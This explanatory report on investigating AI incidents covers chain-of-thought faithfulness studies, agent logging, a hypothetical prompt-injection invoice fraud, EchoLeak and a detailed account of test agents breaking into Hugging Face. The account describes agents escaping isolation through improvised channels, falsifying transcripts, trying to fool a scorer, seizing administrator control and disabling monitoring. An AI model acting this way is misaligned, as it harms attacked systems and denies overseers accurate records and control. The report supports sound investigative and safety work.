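Researchers rarely know the true reason for a driving decision, so it is hard to tell whether a trace reports it accurately. With a language model, they can plant the reason themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

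Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the main test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and size explained little of the difference. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was highest for those that involved breaking rules, such as stolen answers (79.4%), and lowest for statements that the model had given the same answer before (35.5%).

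These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A different method of judging the same answers raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young also compared one run with the hint with one run without it, so some of the changed answers may have come from variation between runs. An investigator cannot use any of these percentages to determine how likely a particular trace is to be complete.

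*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable because a trace may describe real steps and still leave something out. Omissions matter more after an accident, though, because the missing factor may be the one that caused it. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that detects a cyclist, classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign and writes that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the trace would look for a failure to detect the cyclist, when the fault was in the classification.

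Relying on traces seems to be common. Barez and colleagues used an AI model to sort 1,000 recent papers, and judged that 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems depended on the trace being a true account. A trace is still worth recording because it is output from the time of the accident and can suggest what to change in a replay. But as with the transcript of an AI software agent, an investigator needs other evidence before treating it as the explanation for an action.

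### Tracing an error back to training

If brightening the woman's face prevents the delay, the investigator still doesn't know what made the network depend on brightness. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the network with one thing changed, then replay the accident. If the investigator suspects that the training data had too few images of half-hidden pedestrians, the developer could add some and keep everything else the same. Because training involves random choices, the investigator would need several networks trained with the added images and several trained without them to be sure that the images made the difference.

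NVIDIA's comparison of rewards is evidence of this type. The small models started from the same point and received different rewards, so the fall in agreement from 62% to 53% very probably came from rewarding good reasoning alone. But the comparison describes average behaviour over many scenes. Explaining a single error this way is harder, and few outsiders would have the resources to try. NVIDIA's full collection contains 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, and an investigator would depend on the developer for both the data and the computers.

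Methods that avoid retraining the network take less computation but provide weaker evidence. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if a given example had been missing from the training data, but the estimates can be unreliable for deep networks. An investigator can also search the training data for scenes like the accident. If only 40 images out of millions show a head above the bonnet of a van, the shortage of such images is a plausible explanation for the error. She should then check whether the network also fails on other scenes that are just as rare. If it handles most of them well, rarity alone does not explain the error.

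Fixing the error does not show what caused it either. Suppose the developer adds 5,000 images of half-hidden pedestrians and the delay disappears. The old data might have had too few such images, or it might have had plenty with the wrong labels because the labellers had skipped anyone whose legs were hidden. In the second case, the wrong labels would still be in the data and could cause a different error after the next round of training.

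If investigators have found a change that prevents the error in many similar scenes, they can often make a useful safety recommendation without knowing where the error came from. A court deciding whether the developer should have foreseen the error may want to know its origin, which current methods can seldom determine.

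## Logs and outside investigation of AI software agents

An AI software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a bank's payment service. Nearly everything it does passes through software, so its operator could in principle record every step. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically, which is harder to arrange with human employees, but adds that visibility into agents remains limited.

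### What the record must contain

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that mark an agent's actions, monitoring that can stop an action in progress, and activity logs for use after an incident. Later work on agent records builds on this proposal.

In a hypothetical case, a hotel uses one agent to keep its supplier records and another to pay invoices. A fraudster emails a false invoice in the name of the hotel's laundry company, with an instruction in white text to replace the bank details on file. The records agent makes the change, and the payment agent sends £4,800 to the fraudster.

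| Record | Entry in the hotel's log | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model and the software around it, updated the night before | Which version to rerun, and whether to suspect the update |
| Instructions | "Confirm new bank details by telephone" | The hotel had a rule and the records agent broke it |
| Tool calls and results | The full text of the email, including the white text | Where the new account number came from |
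| Permissions | The records agent could change bank details without approval | Why nothing stopped the change |
| Messages between agents | "Laundry details confirmed" | The payment agent received a false assurance |
| Human approvals | A manager approved a screen with the supplier's name and the amount | The manager could not have noticed the new account number |

A log that recorded only "read email" would omit the cause of the fraud. A link to a web page is also not enough, because the page may have changed by the next day. The log needs to include the text the agent received. It should also include the agent's reasoning traces, although these may leave out what influenced an action.

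An investigator can rerun the incident by giving the same model the recorded email instead of a live one. This works only while the model repeats its original steps. If it looks up the laundry company's telephone number, which it didn't do the first time, the log contains no result for that search, and the investigator has to invent a result or stop the rerun.

### Sorting the possible causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or the software that filters its inputs. Contextual factors come from the particular task and the tools and information available. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term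 does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

The hotel's loss has a cause in each group. The software failed to remove hidden text, the fraudster sent a malicious email to an agent with broad permissions, and the model treated part of the email as an instruction. The hotel can tighten the permissions, but only the developer can retrain the model.

Ezell and colleagues applied the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information, they could suggest causes in all three groups, but they could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. The scheme is a good source of hypotheses, but choosing between them requires logs and system documents that Microsoft had not published.

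### How long to keep logs, and who else has a copy

Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact version of the system and a description of its tools. The company would keep the complete logs, a history of changes to the system and details such as the contents of a shopping basket before and after the agent used it.

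In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers have nothing stored. A hotel might not learn of a fraud, for example, until its laundry company sent a payment reminder two months later, when a 30-day log would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer retention where an incident is more likely or would do more damage, such as when an agent can spend money.

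The bank may also have a record of the payment. Under Chan and colleagues' proposal, the payment request could carry an identifier linked to an "agent card", which lists details such as the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the person it works for. The bank's log would then show which agent made the payment, and neither the hotel nor the developer could alter it. But that log would not cover the email, so an investigator would need both logs.

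People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave the identifier off. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments, but this would miss a single fraudster with a laptop. They also warn that a complete log of an agent that handles someone's correspondence would record much of that person's life. They propose limiting the number and detail of the records each party can see. Researchers might get only totals, and an investigator would have to show a compelling need to see records that identify someone.

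Agents can also communicate in ways that nobody planned to record. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews seven incidents that involved several agents. In all seven, the agents communicated through an improvised channel, such as a public wiki or a file-hosting site. A log limited to authorised messages would have missed these exchanges, so operators need to log shared services as well.

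### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI brought in METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

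The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models were involved, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added whether the test had contributed. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response.

METR was independent of OpenAI but investigated at its invitation, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. A manufacturer that joins an NTSB investigation has no such control. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement in drafting the report and negotiating redactions.

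### Checking whether the records were complete

METR relied mainly on a copy of the agents' improvised message board, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and many were millions of words or word fragments long. METR also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for data.

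OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested their coverage by sampling messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. It found the writers of only 3 of the 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

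METR repeated the test on the larger set with 100 random messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and traced another 6 to an agent, though not to a recorded action. Even allowing for the small sample, the agents in the set probably wrote at least 95% of the messages, with some of their activity missing from the records. Any investigator who depends on a company for records could use this check, since it needs only two overlapping sources. Because METR drew the sample from one board, the check could not measure how much the agents had communicated elsewhere, although other searches suggested that the amount was small.

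The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these by finding steps where an agent had displayed the real time and assuming that the steps between them were evenly spaced. For example, if an agent displayed 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, step 220 would be at about 10:10. The estimate would be wrong if one of those steps had taken 20 minutes, so METR checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

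### Using one AI model to investigate others

Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search them for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as joining the attack or trying to deceive people. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

The model left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR corrected the errors it found but expects that others remain.

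GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. A model from another developer would have been a more independent check, but using one might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

### How many agents took part, and why

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. An experimental model that OpenAI had not intended to release powered about 95% of them. Of 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In its search, METR found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent alerted one.

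The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks worked out how to calculate the flag instead. In their reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a calculated flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the calculated flag would have earned full marks.

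Hugging Face's investigation instead indicated that the agents' motive was to get the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR had much better evidence of the motive because it could read the agents' reasoning, though that reasoning may not be a full account. If METR is right, locking away the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

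### What METR could not determine

At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and METR might have missed more skilful falsification. A tamper-evident log would only have preserved the false entries, so the recorder has to run somewhere the agent cannot reach.

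METR could not explain why many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. It also could not replay the incident with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model. This was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented investigators from testing, for example, whether the same agents would have attacked if their tasks had been possible.

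The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the main model. METR had called for investigations that try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of this scope could take weeks or months.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR's, 26 August. It describes several warnings before the attack:

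- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, heavy use by agents made the software store unavailable. Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, made repairs and let testing resume on 7 July.

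The attack on Hugging Face's systems followed from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warning signs. OpenAI had recorded much of the relevant activity, so better logging alone would not have solved the problem without somebody who understood the logs and had the authority to stop the test.

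Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The match between the companies' separate records is strong evidence that they were investigating the same attack.

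METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had retained it, so, like the law firm that reviewed Cruise, it was not a third party. The account of the warnings in May therefore depends largely on OpenAI's word, though the company had little reason to invent details that embarrass it.

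### California's lawsuit

State officials can demand records that METR could only request. On 3 August, 15 states called for more transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The same group formally told the company to preserve its evidence, according to Park's *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served one on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

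California alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings, failed to monitor its tests adequately and misled the public about safety. Xinhua reports that the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. California is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures are comparable only if they use the same definition of lost control, which the court may have to examine.

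OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and cited its technical report and its work with outside investigators as evidence of openness (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Boone adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An outside investigator would need to know when that happened, because a period without alerts might mean only that the alerts were off.

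### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its most detailed logging duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies their contents only for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies. It does not list most of the items in the hotel's log, so a company could log an agent's decisions and leave out its messages to other agents, at least until technical standards settle the details.

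A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it can be sold. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the process is often closer to American self-certification than to type approval. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices where existing safety law already requires it.

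Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody dies and within 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Software updates after a car crash can also affect such analysis.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

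Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them against attack and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the code that asked companies to report the "chain of events" and a root cause analysis. According to Fortune (2026), the code also asks companies to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks.

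It is unclear how far these rules would have applied to the Hugging Face incident. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale but played a much smaller part in the attack.

### Incident reporting in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used only internally. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require an outside audit.

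SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to elicit it. The false transcript entries might qualify, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI could argue that they were aimed at a scorer and did little harm. The warnings in May and June would be even harder to classify as incidents. SB 53 can therefore miss near misses, as can a crash recorder that only a crash will trigger.

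New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely follows the Californian law, but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. A second violation can cost up to $3 million. The shorter deadline will bring officials in sooner, when the company may still know little. OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in one day after discovering it, but took more than a month to publish a full account.

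### Levels of outside access

None of these laws settles how much an outside examiner should see. AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, wants independent audits of the leading AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and more than 30 others, defines these audits as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Such an audit covers the company's practices as well as its models.

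The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. According to The Decoder, level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system and roughly matches current practice, with limited testing and restricted access to models. At level 4, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The Decoder calls this "treaty-grade", meaning good enough for countries that do not trust each other.

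A higher level requires more kinds of access, and each kind answers different questions:

| Access | What an examiner can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the public product | How it responds to chosen inputs | Whether the model or an added filter produced a refusal |
| Querying the model without filters, with its full reasoning | What it can do if the filters fail | How it behaves in real use |
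| The model's weights and internal values | Which internal features affect an output | What the company knew and did |
| Logs and internal documents | What happened, and whether staff followed the company's rules | Anything the company did not record or hand over |
| Staff interviews and direct searches of records | Why people made decisions, and whether the records are complete | What nobody knows or is willing to disclose |

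METR's access does not fit neatly into a single level. It had unedited reasoning, more than a thousand transcripts and interviews with staff, which is far more than most outside testers get, but it could not query the main model or search for records itself. Querying the model would matter more to an auditor assessing a company in advance than to an accident investigator, who can learn a good deal from the logs.

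AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Their donations suggest some support within the industry for audits, though an institute that sets standards for these companies will have to show that the money does not influence it.

### Developers' concerns

Some of the companies' objections are the familiar ones about trade secrets and privacy. Agent logs add a security problem, because a complete record of a successful break-in shows how to repeat it. It may also reveal working passwords and flaws that other companies have not yet fixed. OpenAI's report withholds the name of one affected company, and METR left out search terms that would have identified others. Such details can wait until the affected companies have made repairs.

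Reasoning traces are commercially sensitive because a competitor could use them to learn how a model works or to train its own. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers of the public version can follow the argument but cannot check the paraphrases against the original passages.

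Deeper access creates security risks, because thieves could steal a model's weights from an auditor who holds a copy, and attackers could break in through a connection used to search a company's logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators work at the company's premises or through a restricted connection, as METR did. This protects the data well, but the company still controls the equipment and the timetable. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many details are legitimately confidential, and gives this as a reason to use expert auditors rather than rely on publication.

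Companies also worry about legal liability. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from documenting incidents thoroughly. OpenAI invited METR to investigate and was sued less than three months after the report came out, which may make other companies wary of doing the same. Separate rules for safety investigations, like those in aviation, would reduce this fear, but no AI investigator yet has such rules or the power to demand records under them.

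### When a model can recognise a test

An auditor may have full access to a model and still get misleading results if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made cars behave differently in emissions tests, but a language model could learn to behave differently in tests during training without anyone intending it. Test tasks often have recognisable features, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or questions from a published benchmark.

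Suppose that a model breaks its instructions in 4% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Auditors would measure a rate of 0.1 × 4%, or 0.4%. In 1,000 tests they would see about 4 violations instead of 40. Running more tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the rate in ordinary tasks.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked out which test they were taking and had read the research paper about it. Much of what they did, including falsifying transcripts, was a response to how they expected to be scored, so recognising a test does not always make a model behave better.

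An agent that behaves badly in a test may not do so in ordinary use. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its products, and says those safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe. METR thinks filters for hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not investigate this.

Auditors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real tasks, with personal data removed. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in logs of ordinary use. If a model breaks its instructions in 0.4% of tests and 4% of similar logged tasks, the tests understate the risk. However, companies may have kept logs of ordinary use for only 30 days or not at all.
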